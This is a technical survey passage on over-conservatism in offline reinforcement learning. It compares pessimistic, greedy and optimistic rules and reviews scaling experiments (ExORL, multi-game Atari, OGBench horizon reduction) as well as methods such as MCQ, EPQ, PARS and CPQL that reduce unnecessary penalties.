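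Penalties with proven guarantees are much larger than 1/√n. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses C · H · log(HSA/δ) / √n for problems with S states, A actions and H steps, where n is the number of times the dataset contains a state-action pair, C is a constant and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 50 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, this is about 106/√n. If each reward is at most 1, no policy can return more than 10, yet the penalty for one pair exceeds 10 until the dataset contains that pair more than 110 times. A user who applied this formula literally would get an extremely conservative policy.

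### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Jin and colleagues divide the loss of any learned policy into three parts. *Spurious correlation* is the loss from choosing actions because their estimated values happen to be too high. *Intrinsic uncertainty* comes from imprecise estimates of the value of the optimal policy's actions. *Optimization error* comes from failing to pick the action with the highest estimate, so a greedy policy has none. A valid penalty removes spurious correlation from the bound but leaves intrinsic uncertainty.

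The remaining loss is also provably unavoidable. For every algorithm, there is a task and a dataset on which the algorithm's expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. Removing the penalty would not eliminate this loss, because it comes from the limits of the data.

The theorem concerns the hardest tasks, and many others are easier. The maximum loss that pessimistic value iteration guarantees is also larger than the loss the theorem proves unavoidable, by a factor of roughly d · H, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features that describe a state-action pair. If every pair has its own feature, a task with 50 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has d · H = 2,000. A version of the algorithm that uses separate data for each step replaces d with its square root in the penalty. Even with this smaller penalty, an algorithm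 could meet the guarantee and still lose far more than necessary.

Some of the unavoidable loss comes from actions missing from the log. For one-step tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that the loss from states where the best action never appears is at most 4 · S · C\* / (9N), where S is the number of states, N is the number of samples and C\* is the concentrability coefficient from the comparison with cloning. With 50 states, C\* = 2 and 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.004.

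If the log contains no data on some state that the optimal policy visits, C\* is infinite. Jiang and Xie's argument still guarantees a result close to the best policy that the data cover well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that consistent improvement is impossible from the data alone in this case, which is too strong if it means any improvement at all. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) calls coverage of one optimal policy "arguably the weakest assumption needed" for learning the optimal value.

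Jin and colleagues' guarantee holds whatever the data covers, as long as the logged rewards and transitions come from the task itself. But its penalty formula assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in features known in advance, or that the values belong to a similarly well-behaved class. The formula doesn't apply to deep networks, which learn their own features, so the theorem doesn't show whether CQL's penalty is large enough to cover a network's errors or larger than necessary.

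### Why pessimism is not always the best rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether pessimism has any special advantage. They study rules that pick the action with the highest value of

average reward + α / √n.

A negative α gives the LCB rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives the *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule, an optimistic rule that online learners use to explore. Xiao and colleagues prove that all these rules are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too far from zero in either direction. This means no other rule has a much smaller loss on its own worst problem. For all of them, the worst-case loss depends on the action that appears least often in the log.

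The earlier example shows why the worst case can't distinguish the rules. Suppose A's mean is known to be 0.60 and B's true mean is either 0.75 or 0.45. The log contains 25 rewards from B, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives each rule's expected loss over such logs.

| Rule | Picks B if B's average exceeds | Loss if B's true mean is 0.75 | Loss if B's true mean is 0.45 |
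|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (LCB) | 0.79 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Optimistic (UCB) | 0.41 | 0.007 | 0.087 |

Pessimism loses 13 times as much as optimism when B is good, and the reverse is true when B is bad. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that for any algorithm, there is a problem on which it loses arbitrarily many times more than some other minimax-optimal algorithm. The result concerns ratios, so both losses may be tiny.

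In their simulations with 100 actions, LCB did best when the behavior policy mostly chose the best or tenth-best action. UCB did best when the behavior policy rarely chose the good actions and often chose the rest. With two actions, each rule won about half the time, but LCB won more often as the number of actions grew. These comparisons assumed that the frequently logged actions were picked at random. Real logs may favor LCB more, since the people or controllers that produced them were usually trying to choose well.

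Xiao and colleagues found a criterion that does favor pessimism. It divides a rule's loss by the error expected in estimating the best action's value, even when that action is known. In the example, this error is about 0.01 if A is best and 0.2 if B is best. The worst ratio is about 0.7 for the pessimistic rule, 3.4 for the greedy rule and 8.7 for the optimistic one. However, the criterion gives little weight to large losses when the best action is rare in the log, which is when over-conservatism does the most damage.

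*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* finds LCB close to optimal, which seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues. The two results use different worst cases, as Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. The *Bridging* analysis fixes C\*, which limits how rare the best action can be in the log, and Xiao and colleagues do not. Even with C\* fixed, picking the most common action works better than LCB in bandits when the best action makes up more than half of the log. Sentenac and colleagues also recommend optimism if the learner will collect data for a long time after deployment, and pessimism if it won't.

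Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, agree that pessimism may not have a special role, but find a use for it in a related problem where the learner sees only the rewards of another policy's actions. Estimating rewards slightly pessimistically makes the learner's guarantee against any comparison policy depend on how well the data cover that policy, instead of on the least-covered action, even when the comparison policy never takes that action.

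Pessimism also guards against a low return, which is a different goal from limiting the loss relative to the best action. In the original example, A's mean lies between 0.59 and 0.61 and B's between 0.55 and 0.95. LCB picks A, which could be up to 0.36 worse than B, while B could be at most 0.06 worse than A. Jiang and Xie point out that the two goals can lead to different choices, and that choosing at random between actions can reduce the worst-case loss further. Here, picking B with probability 6/7 and A otherwise limits the expected loss to about 0.05.

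If the goal is a low average loss instead of a low worst-case loss, pessimism is unnecessary. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that picking the action with the highest expected reward, given the data and one's prior beliefs, does at least as well on average as any other rule. In the table's example, if B is equally likely to be good or bad, the greedy rule has the lowest average loss, 0.034 compared with 0.047 for LCB.

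Prior beliefs can justify caution, however. If nine out of ten rarely logged actions are bad, LCB's average loss falls to 0.015, while the greedy rule's stays at 0.034. The best rule here is even stricter than LCB. It picks B only if B's average exceeds about 0.89, and its average loss is 0.013. Buckman and colleagues think most real tasks are like this, with far more bad policies than good ones.

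These bandit results don't show that a deep learner can do without conservatism. A bandit has no next state, so an overestimate can't spread through bootstrapping, and the number of times each action appears in its log can be counted exactly.

### Avoidable loss

Buckman and colleagues compare naive algorithms, which treat the data as an accurate picture of the environment, with pessimistic ones. Let u(π) be the uncertainty about a policy's value, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the strength of pessimism. With high probability, the loss is at most

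min over π of [ J(π\*) − J(π) + (1 + α) · u(π) ] + (1 − α) · max over π of u(π).

At α = 0 the algorithm is naive, and the last term is small only if the data are informative about every policy. At α = 1 that term disappears, and one good policy with low uncertainty is enough to make the bound small. In the example with 25 samples of B, raising α from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from 0.21 to 0.02 if A is better by 0.15, and from 0.36 to 0.17 if B is better by 0.15.

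This bound can't show when an algorithm is too conservative. Raising α never increases it, because no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one, so the bound is always at its lowest under full pessimism. Buckman and colleagues still expect that the best α generally lies between the extremes.

Their analysis is more useful for comparing kinds of penalty. Uncertainty-aware algorithms penalize a policy for uncertainty about its value. *Proximal* algorithms penalize it for differing from the logged behavior, and Buckman and colleagues put BCQ, BEAR and CQL in this family. They show that a proximal penalty is equivalent to assuming the greatest possible uncertainty about every departure from the data, even when the log contains plenty of evidence about the alternative. With their scaling and γ = 0.99, the proximal algorithm becomes pure imitation when α is 0.01 or more. The penalty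 persists even with unlimited data.

The loss from such a penalty is avoidable in principle. In the earlier two-action example, where the learner knew both rewards exactly, CQL's penalty lost three quarters of the possible gain at α = 0.1. The LCB rule would have lost nothing, because there was no uncertainty to subtract.

Buckman and colleagues tested this on an 8-by-8 grid, where they could count how often each state-action pair appeared. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did better than imitation, the naive algorithm and the proximal one. They also trained neural networks on four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games, using 500,000 transitions from policies that ranged from nearly optimal to random. They tested only the proximal form of pessimism there, because they knew of no valid way to compute a network's uncertainty.

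The proximal method copied near-optimal data well and improved somewhat on more varied data, whereas the naive method did well on varied data and badly on near-optimal data. But on Freeway, the proximal method barely beat imitation, while the naive method was close to optimal when the data were partly random. Buckman and colleagues used one penalty strength for all four games and tuned it only on Breakout, so a weaker penalty might have recovered some of the loss on Freeway.

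Ensemble methods such as SAC-N and MSG are closer to the uncertainty-aware approach. The pessimistic guarantee would cover them only if, for every state and action, the penalty from the critics' disagreement were at least as large as the critics' error. Buckman and colleagues do not consider ensembles a theoretically well-motivated measure of uncertainty.

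## Does the cost shrink with more data and larger models?

Pessimism compensates for uncertainty, which falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged steps. A penalty that scales with this uncertainty nearly vanishes in a large dataset, but one with a fixed coefficient does not. CQL's loss averages both the penalty and the Bellman error over the data, so a fixed coefficient α gives the penalty the same relative weight with a thousand transitions as with a billion.

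In the two-action example, the better action makes up 10% of the log. Suppose one learner sets α to 1/√N and another keeps it at 0.1.

| Logged steps | α = 1/√N | Return with α = 1/√N | Return with α fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1625 | 1.1625 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.275 | 1.1625 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 1.3875 | 1.1625 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 1.5 | 1.1625 |

With the shrinking coefficient, the gain over the behavior policy doubles each time the data quadruples, until the learner always takes the better action at 1,600 steps. With the fixed coefficient, the learner takes that action 32.5% of the time however much data it has, even though the risk that justified the penalty soon becomes very small. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a learner with no penalty has about a 7% chance of preferring the wrong action after 100 steps and about a 0.1% chance after 400.

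Shrinking α is still a crude remedy, because CQL's penalty depends on how rare an action is relative to the others. Removing the loss takes 4 / (bΔ)² steps, where b is the better action's share of the log and Δ is its advantage in reward. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, it takes 160,000 steps, and the log then contains the better action 1,600 times. The LCB rule, with its allowance of 1/√n, would switch to the better action after about 325 steps if the logged averages matched the true ones.

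Neither more data from the same policy nor a larger model helps with actions that never appear in the log. Another million steps would mostly repeat that policy's choices, so the variety of the data may matter more than the amount.

### Data gathered by exploring

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tested offline learners on data from programs that explore, rather than from agents that try to do a task well. In its benchmark, ExORL, a program first explores a simulated environment for 1,000 episodes, or a million transitions, without any reward. The researchers then choose a task, compute the reward for each logged transition and train an offline learner on the result, so one dataset can serve several tasks.

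The datasets came from nine exploration methods. The simplest acts at random, and the others look for situations that a predictive model gets wrong, spread out over as many states as possible, or learn a set of distinct skills. The study trained five algorithms on each dataset: behavior cloning, CQL, TD3+BC, CRR (which clones the logged actions that its critic rates well) and unpenalized TD3. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

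TD3 usually beat all three conservative methods on a pole-balancing task, a two-legged running robot and a robot arm that reaches for a target. It also usually beat them when a simulated walker had to stand, walk or run, with the same exploration data used for all three tasks. The best policies nearly solved standing and walking. On the running robot they remained well below the optimal policy, probably because the exploration data contained too few fast-moving states, a problem that removing conservatism cannot fix.

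TD3+BC is essentially TD3 with a cloning term, so the amount by which it underperforms TD3 is close to a direct measure of over-conservatism. Exploration data, like replay data, cover several actions in similar states, which leaves the critic with little extrapolation error for the cloning term to prevent. The term still pulls the policy toward the logged actions, which came from several behaviors unrelated to the task.

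The size of the deficit depends on how Yarats and colleagues chose the coefficients. They tuned every method on data collected by a TD3 agent while it learned to run, then kept those settings for the exploration data. For TD3+BC they tried α from 0.01 to 50 and chose the usual 2.5. A larger α would have brought TD3+BC closer to TD3, so some or all of its deficit comes from tuning. For CQL they tried values from 0.01 to 10 and chose 0.01, the weakest penalty in the range and 500 to 1,000 times below the common settings of 5 and 10. CQL still usually lost to TD3. However, the same α can be a strong penalty on one reward scale and a weak one on another, and CQL differs from TD3 in more than its penalty.

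### More exploration data, and the exceptions

Yarats and colleagues collected datasets of 100,000 to 10 million transitions with the walker and trained policies on two tasks, walking and running. Return generally rose with dataset size for all nine exploration methods and all five learners. On the running task, the gains began to level off by 10 million transitions, before the policies reached the optimum.

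TD3 performed best at every dataset size, including the smallest. The conservative methods improved with more data but did not catch up, which fits the prediction for a fixed coefficient. Sample size does not easily explain TD3's lead at 100,000 transitions, because a penalty should help most on a small dataset. The variety of the exploration data probably mattered more than the number of transitions.

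TD3 lost its advantage when the data came from an agent learning the same task. There, TD3+BC was the strongest method, and cloning also did fairly well. But these data were poor for training on any other task. With the walker, TD3 scored 106% higher on average across four tasks when it trained on exploration data than when it trained on data from an agent that had learned to stand.

Yarats and colleagues also mixed exploration data with task-directed data, keeping the total at a million transitions. With 25% exploration data, TD3 did nearly as well on a new task as with exploration data alone. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploration data was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC trained only on task-directed data. A user who can collect a little exploratory data may therefore not need the penalty. A hospital cannot collect data this way, and exploration can also go wrong in a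 simulator. With the robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, because those methods moved the arm into useless positions outside its workspace.

### Larger networks on forty Atari games

ExORL's tasks are small. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) describes a much larger test, in which a single network learned to play 40 Atari games with scaled Q-learning, a modified version of CQL. The data were the training records of agents that had each learned one game online. One dataset contained the first 20% of each record, and the other contained all of it.

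The table gives scores as a percentage of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games so that a few extreme results don't dominate. The comparison is with the decision transformer, an imitation method.

| Data | Transitions | Average score in the data | Decision transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% of training | 400 million | 51 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| All of training | 2 billion | 93.5 | 111.8 | 114.1 |

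Scaled Q-learning scored about 27 points above the data's average on the smaller dataset and about 21 above it on the larger one. Its score rose by 36 points, but the data's average rose by 42.5, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of better data. The smaller margin on the better data is consistent with results on D4RL, where learning from rewards has the largest advantage over imitation when the data are varied and mediocre.

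The effect of network size is easier to isolate because the researchers kept α at 0.05 throughout. They compared ResNet image-processing networks, whose names give the number of layers, and two ways of training the critic. One trains it to predict a single value by minimizing the squared Bellman error. The other trains it as a classifier that predicts a probability for each of a set of possible returns. The scores below are medians over the 40 games, so they don't match those in the previous table.

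| Critic | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 41.1 | 59.5 |
| Classification | 53.5 | 98.9 |

With the classification loss and the same penalty coefficient α, the larger network scored 45 points higher than the smaller one. Someone who had trained only the smaller network might have blamed the penalty for the low score and lowered α. A different α might have suited the smaller network better, but the effect of a network being too small can clearly be mistaken for over-conservatism.

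Stabilizing the network had a similar effect. In a smaller experiment on a few games, rescaling the critic's internal features to a fixed length raised the median score from 50.9 to 78.0 with 34 layers, from 73.9 to 83.5 with 50, and from 80.4 to 98.0 with 101.

Larger networks don't always help. With IMPALA, an image network common in reinforcement learning, CQL's score fell as the network grew. The score also fell for a method that imitates actions conditioned on the desired return, with no value penalty, so the researchers attribute most of the problem to the network design.

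In the Atari experiments, scaled Q-learning needed its pessimism penalty to perform well on average. This seems to conflict with ExORL, where the unpenalized learner usually performed best. A likely reason is that each Atari dataset was recorded from an agent that was still improving at one game, so it covers few actions besides those the agent favored, even with millions of transitions per game. Each of the main Atari results also comes from a single training run, because training the networks took so much compute.

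*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) offers a possible reason why larger critics learn better. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues trained agents online with networks between 256 and 4,096 units wide and measured the Bellman error on transitions held out of training. This error fell as the network grew. With small networks, larger training batches reduced the error on the training data but often raised it on the held-out data.

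To find the cause, they trained an extra critic only to reproduce the main critic's targets. When the main critic was small, the held-out error stayed high even when the extra critic was much larger, so the small network's targets were poor. A conservative penalty protects against bad targets, so a large critic that produces better ones may need a weaker penalty. This is only an inference, because these agents collected their own data and had no conservative penalty.

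### From a million transitions to a billion

The Atari experiment increased the number of tasks, while *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used harder ones. It tested four of the most difficult settings in the OGBench family: two puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons to switch off a grid of lights, a task with eight cubes to move, and a giant maze for a simulated humanoid. For each setting, Park and colleagues generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions, the largest about a thousand times the usual size.

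The researchers tried to remove every source of difficulty except the decisions themselves. They gave the learners exact positions instead of camera images and dropped some goals that might have required behavior outside the data. The data came from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked to random places. To check that such data were good enough, they trained the same learners on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, and the learners generally improved as the datasets grew.

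The methods tested were cloning, IQL, SAC+BC and CRL, a goal-reaching method that learns which states are likely to follow an action and doesn't bootstrap. SAC+BC resembles TD3+BC but samples its actions. Its α multiplies the cloning term, so a larger α holds the policy closer to the data. IQL extracts its policy here by maximizing the critic's value with a cloning term, so all four methods stay near the data in some way.

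The table gives success rates in percent over five goals. The multi-step version of SAC+BC and SHARSA are Park and colleagues' remedies.

| Task and method | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-button puzzle, IQL | 8 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 20-button puzzle, CRL | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle, multi-step SAC+BC | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
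| 20-button puzzle, SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle, IQL | 0 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| 24-button puzzle, CRL | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 24-button puzzle, SAC+BC | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 24-button puzzle, multi-step SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| 24-button puzzle, SHARSA | 0 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| Eight cubes, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight cubes, SHARSA | 0 | 16 | 36 | 21 |

Cloning without any of the remedies scored 0 or 1 throughout the table. On the 20-button puzzle, IQL and SAC+BC plateaued near 20% because they solved one of the five goals most of the time and never solved the other four, even with a billion transitions. The humanoid maze was easier. CRL reached 84% there with 10 million transitions, while SAC+BC reached 25% with the same amount of data and 36% with 100 million.

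The shortfall grew with the data. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC had the best score of any method with a million transitions, but with a billion it scored 80 points below SHARSA trained on the same data.

Larger models didn't close the gap. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC on the billion-transition datasets with networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the size of their smallest. The largest took eight days to train. The success rate rose on some tasks, then levelled off or sometimes fell. Transformers and longer training helped on some tasks, but neither was generally as effective as the remedies. Using ten critics instead of two made almost no difference.

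### Errors that build up over a long task

Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Q-learning bootstraps, so small errors in the critic's estimates add up from the goal back to the start.

They tested this with a task in which an agent passes through a row of states. In each state, one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start, so it has to learn the correct action in every state. It receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version whose targets add up 64 logged rewards before using the critic's estimate. Neither learner needed or used conservatism because the data covered the states and actions evenly.

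As the row grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step learner's success rate dropped faster. Both learners had similar Bellman errors, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. These errors are especially harmful near the start. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so the two actions' true values differ by 1. If every target added an error of 0.01, the total after 4,096 one-step targets would be about 41, which could easily hide that difference. After 64 targets of 64 steps each, the total would be 0.64. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped the one-step learner little or not at all.

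On the four hard tasks, the multi-step version of SAC+BC uses the same idea with targets of 25 or 50 steps. SHARSA also shortens the policy's task. It trains one cloned policy to propose a state to reach 25 or 50 steps later, and another to choose the actions that lead there. When the policy runs, SHARSA samples 32 proposed states and uses the one with the highest critic value. As in one-step policy improvement, the critic evaluates only the behavior policy.

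### How much of the shortfall is conservatism?

The row-of-states test shows that a learner can fail on long tasks even with no conservatism. It doesn't show how much of the shortfall on the four hard tasks is due to their length. Park and colleagues report no unconstrained runs on those tasks, and ExORL suggests that an unconstrained learner can do well on data with good coverage.

SHARSA's success is evidence that the constraint does not cause most of the loss. Its policies only imitate the data, apart from the choice among 32 proposals, so in some respects it is tied more closely to the data than SAC+BC is. It still solved the 20-button puzzle in 96% of attempts, compared with 16% for SAC+BC. When Park and colleagues replaced SHARSA's critic with IQL's, which favors the better logged choices, the results didn't improve. The length of the critic's targets can't explain the whole gain, though,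 because SHARSA also changes policy extraction, which an earlier study led by Park had found can limit scaling.

The multi-step version of SAC+BC makes a cleaner comparison because it keeps the same networks and the same kind of constraint. It raised success on the 20-button puzzle from 16% to 71%. Its best α was also smaller (0.1 instead of 0.3 on both puzzles, and 0.03 instead of 0.1 in the humanoid maze), so the constraint was about three times weaker. More accurate values may have allowed a weaker constraint, in which case errors over long tasks and over-conservatism are partly the same problem. The smaller α could also come from a change in the scale of the critic's values.

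Long tasks can also make a fixed constraint stricter in some states than in others. In these tasks the best possible value of a state is roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ is 0.999. An action that saves 10 steps raises the value by 0.0037 at 1,000 steps from the goal, but by only 0.0005 at 3,000 steps. The cloning term is the same size in both states, so the incentive to choose the better action is over seven times weaker relative to that term at 3,000 steps.

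Park and colleagues reduced this effect by replacing the value given to the policy with its logit, log(Q / (1 − Q)). The same 10 steps then change the logit by 0.016 at the shorter distance and 0.011 at the longer one, a ratio of only 1.5. They found that using the logit was crucial on long tasks because it applies the constraint more evenly. An uneven constraint is a form of over-conservatism that more data would not remove.

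The multi-step remedies are also conservative in a way. A 50-step target includes the rewards from 50 logged steps, so it is accurate only if the behavior in the data was close to optimal over such short stretches. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation. With data from a poor policy, the critic's value estimates would reflect that policy's mistakes.

### When more data lowered the score

Success didn't always rise with the size of the dataset, even for the remedies. On the eight-cube task, SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion. The same pair of cloned policies without a critic scored 26% and 27%. On one of the five goals, choosing by the critic's values raised success from 23% to 58% with the smaller dataset, but lowered it from 29% to 6% with the larger one.

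Too little training may partly explain the drop. Every run had 5 million updates on batches of 1,024 transitions, so each transition was sampled about 50 times with the dataset of 100 million, but only about five times with the dataset of a billion. Cloning apparently needed fewer passes through the data than the critic did. A wrongly transferred coefficient or a stricter constraint does not explain the drop, because SHARSA has no cloning coefficient and used 32 proposals at both dataset sizes.

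In the humanoid maze, SHARSA scored 65% with 10 million transitions and 53% with 100 million. A version that also uses a critic to choose individual actions fell from 85% to 68%. Multi-step SAC+BC rose from 82% to 91% with the same increase in data, so the larger dataset was no less useful. IQL's decline on the 24-button puzzle, from 18% to 12%, is too small to mean much given the variation between runs.

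Park and colleagues tuned each method's constraint on the billion-transition data and used the same setting for the smaller datasets. The Atari experiments also used a single α, and Yarats and colleagues kept their coefficients fixed as the amount of exploration data grew. These curves therefore show how return changes with data when the coefficient is constant. To find out whether the best coefficient falls as 1/√N, or falls at all, researchers would have to tune it again at each dataset size.

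## Which changes to value learning reduce over-conservatism?

CQL lowers the estimated value of any action that the learned policy takes more often than it appears in the data, even if the data contain thousands of examples of it. Reducing the penalty weight α weakens the penalty for all actions, including untried ones, where it is useful. Several successors to CQL still protect against untried actions but stop penalizing the others.

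### Valuing unseen actions just below the best seen one

MCQ stops penalizing actions for being rare. Its operator applies the usual Q-learning update to every action in the data's support. An action outside the support in state s instead receives the value

max over supported a′ of Q(s, a′) − δ

where δ is a very small positive number. An unseen action is then never the best choice, but its value is barely lower, so there is no steep drop at the edge of the data. In the two-action example, both logged actions keep their true values of 1.0 and 1.5, however rare the better one is. A third, untried action that the critic overestimates at 25 gets a value just under 1.5. Lyu and colleagues prove for small problems that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behavior policy.

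In tasks with continuous actions, nobody can check whether the behavior policy would ever take a given action. The practical algorithm therefore trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions, and minimizes

λ · E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ] + (1 − λ) · E[ (Q(s, a_π) − y′)² ]

The first term is the ordinary Bellman error on logged actions. In the second term, a_π is an action from the learned policy, and y′ is the highest value among 10 actions sampled from the generative model. The method uses the lower of two critics' estimates. At λ = 1, the method becomes SAC, with no protection against out-of-distribution actions.

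The second term covers every action the policy proposes, including those the data supports, so it brings back some of the penalty on rare actions. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the policy always takes the better action, which makes up 10% of the log. Ten samples miss that action about 35% of the time, and its learned value settles near 1.36 instead of 1.5. If the action makes up 1% of the log, its learned value settles near 1.05. The policy still prefers it in both cases because y′ can't fall below the common action's value of 1.0, whereas CQL's penalty has no such floor.

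The protection depends on the generative model's accuracy. Lyu and colleagues bound the extra overestimation by (1 − (1 − 2ε)^N) · r_max / (1 − γ), where ε measures the model's error, N is the number of samples and r_max is the largest reward. With ε = 0.01, N = 10, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 18, while no true value exceeds 100. In their experiments, N made little difference. Values collapsed when λ was 0.3 or 0.5, but settings from 0.7 to just below 1 generally worked well.

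### Penalizing only states with thin coverage

*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yeom, Jo et al., 2024) demonstrates CQL's unnecessary penalty on a simulated pendulum with one action dimension. When the logged actions were spread evenly from −2 to 2 and the policy's actions clustered around 0, the data covered the policy completely. CQL still gave the actions near 0 a large negative bias, which grew with α. The same policy needs a penalty when the logged actions cluster around −1 and 1, because few are near 0.

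Their method, EPQ, multiplies CQL's penalty in each state by the factor

f(s) = average over the policy's actions of min(1, c / π_β(a|s))

where c is a threshold that the user sets. The factor is 1 if the policy's actions are rarer than the threshold and shrinks toward zero as they become more common. In the two-action example with c = 0.05, a policy that always takes the better action has a factor of 0.5, so its penalty falls from 9α to 4.5α. EPQ also gives more weight to logged actions with high returns before it computes how rare an action is. If the weights are the exponentials of the true rewards, the better action's share rises from 10% to about 15%, and the penalty drops to about 2.7α.

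Yeom and colleagues argue that the threshold should fall as the dataset grows, since the same share of a larger dataset contains more examples. CQL's fixed coefficient doesn't adjust for dataset size, and EPQ users have to adjust the threshold by hand. The best threshold also varied enormously between datasets. It was about five times the probability density of uniformly random actions on medium Hopper data but around 10⁻¹⁸ on medium HalfCheetah data, which nearly switches off the penalty for any action to which the estimated behavior policy gives even a tiny probability. Unpenalized SAC also beat CQL on average on the HalfCheetah dataset, so a penalty probably had little to prevent there.

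### Choosing the level of conservatism at test time

With CQL, the user chooses one level of conservatism before training. In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) train one critic for many levels at once. The critic takes an extra input δ, between 0 and 1, that sets how conservative the estimate is. Q(s, a, δ) is the largest number that the true optimal value reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

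In its simplest form, the training target subtracts α · √(log(1/δ) / n), where n is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the log. In the earlier bandit, action A appears 10,000 times with an average reward of 0.60, and action B appears 25 times with an average of 0.75. With α = 1, A is worth 0.58 and B 0.40 at δ = 0.05, while A is worth 0.60 and B 0.69 at δ = 0.9. The same critic can therefore produce a policy that picks A or one that picks B, depending on δ. For each δ, the full update also computes targets for all smaller values and keeps the highest, which makes the lower bound tighter.

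Counting state-action pairs is difficult with neural networks, so the practical version uses a CQL-style penalty that weakens as visits to a state increase. Hong and colleagues found that networks estimated state visits more reliably than state-action visits.

As the policy runs, it compares its observations so far with the values predicted at each level of δ and favors the levels that fit best. It can therefore become less cautious during a run, which a CQL policy cannot do. Hong and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier conservative algorithms on tasks with discrete actions, including Atari games. They did not develop a version for continuous actions. Adjusting δ probably helps less in short runs, or when a cautious start keeps the policy away from states that would show its caution is unnecessary.

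### Penalizing only impossible actions

CQL penalizes many actions that a robot could usefully take. PARS, the method in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), directly penalizes only actions that the robot cannot perform. It addresses a known weakness of common neural networks, which tend to continue a trend in a straight line beyond their data. If the critic's values rise toward the edge of the logged actions, they keep rising outside it. On medium Hopper data, the logged actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible size, while the actions that a critic trained on those data valued most highly averaged 0.95.

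When possible actions lie between −1 and 1, PARS samples impossible actions with magnitudes 100 to 2,000 times that limit and trains the critic to give them the lowest value the task allows. This makes the critic's value estimates fall as actions move beyond the data. Sampling impossible actions closer to the possible range lowered return, probably because the penalty then also distorted the values of possible actions.

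PARS also multiplies the rewards by a large constant and applies *layer normalization*, which keeps the signals inside the network on a fixed scale. To fit the larger targets, the network has to distinguish more finely between similar inputs, so raising the value of a logged action has less effect on the values of distant actions. On the ant mazes, return rose with the reward scale when the network used layer normalization, and adding the penalty raised it further.

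Some of this gain may come from a more accurate critic rather than milder conservatism. IQL does not evaluate unseen actions during training, yet reward scaling with layer normalization raised its score on a large ant maze from 45.4 to 60.4. Adding the penalty on impossible actions raised it only to 60.6. PARS also remains conservative in other ways. It keeps the cloning term from TD3+BC, and its policy maximizes the lowest estimate from 4 or 10 critics.

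### Longer targets with a weaker penalty

CPQL keeps CQL's penalty but changes the training target. An ordinary target adds one logged reward to the critic's value for the learned policy's next action, which may be out of distribution. CPQL uses Peng's Q(λ), a method from online learning that follows the logged run for longer. Over stretches of up to five logged steps, it works backward with

G_t = r_t + γ · [ (1 − λ) · Q(s_{t+1}, a_π) + λ · G_{t+1} ]

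where a_π is the learned policy's action in the next state and G_{t+1} is the same target one step later in the log. This λ is unrelated to MCQ's. At λ = 0 the target is the ordinary one, and a larger λ relies more on what happened in the logged run.

In the first example of bootstrapping, overestimating an untried action at 25 instead of 10 raised the preceding target from 10 to 23.5. With λ = 0.7, and a correct value of 10 for the next logged action, the target is

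1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10) = 14.05.

The error falls from 13.5 to about 4. The penalty has less overestimation to correct, so a smaller α can be enough.

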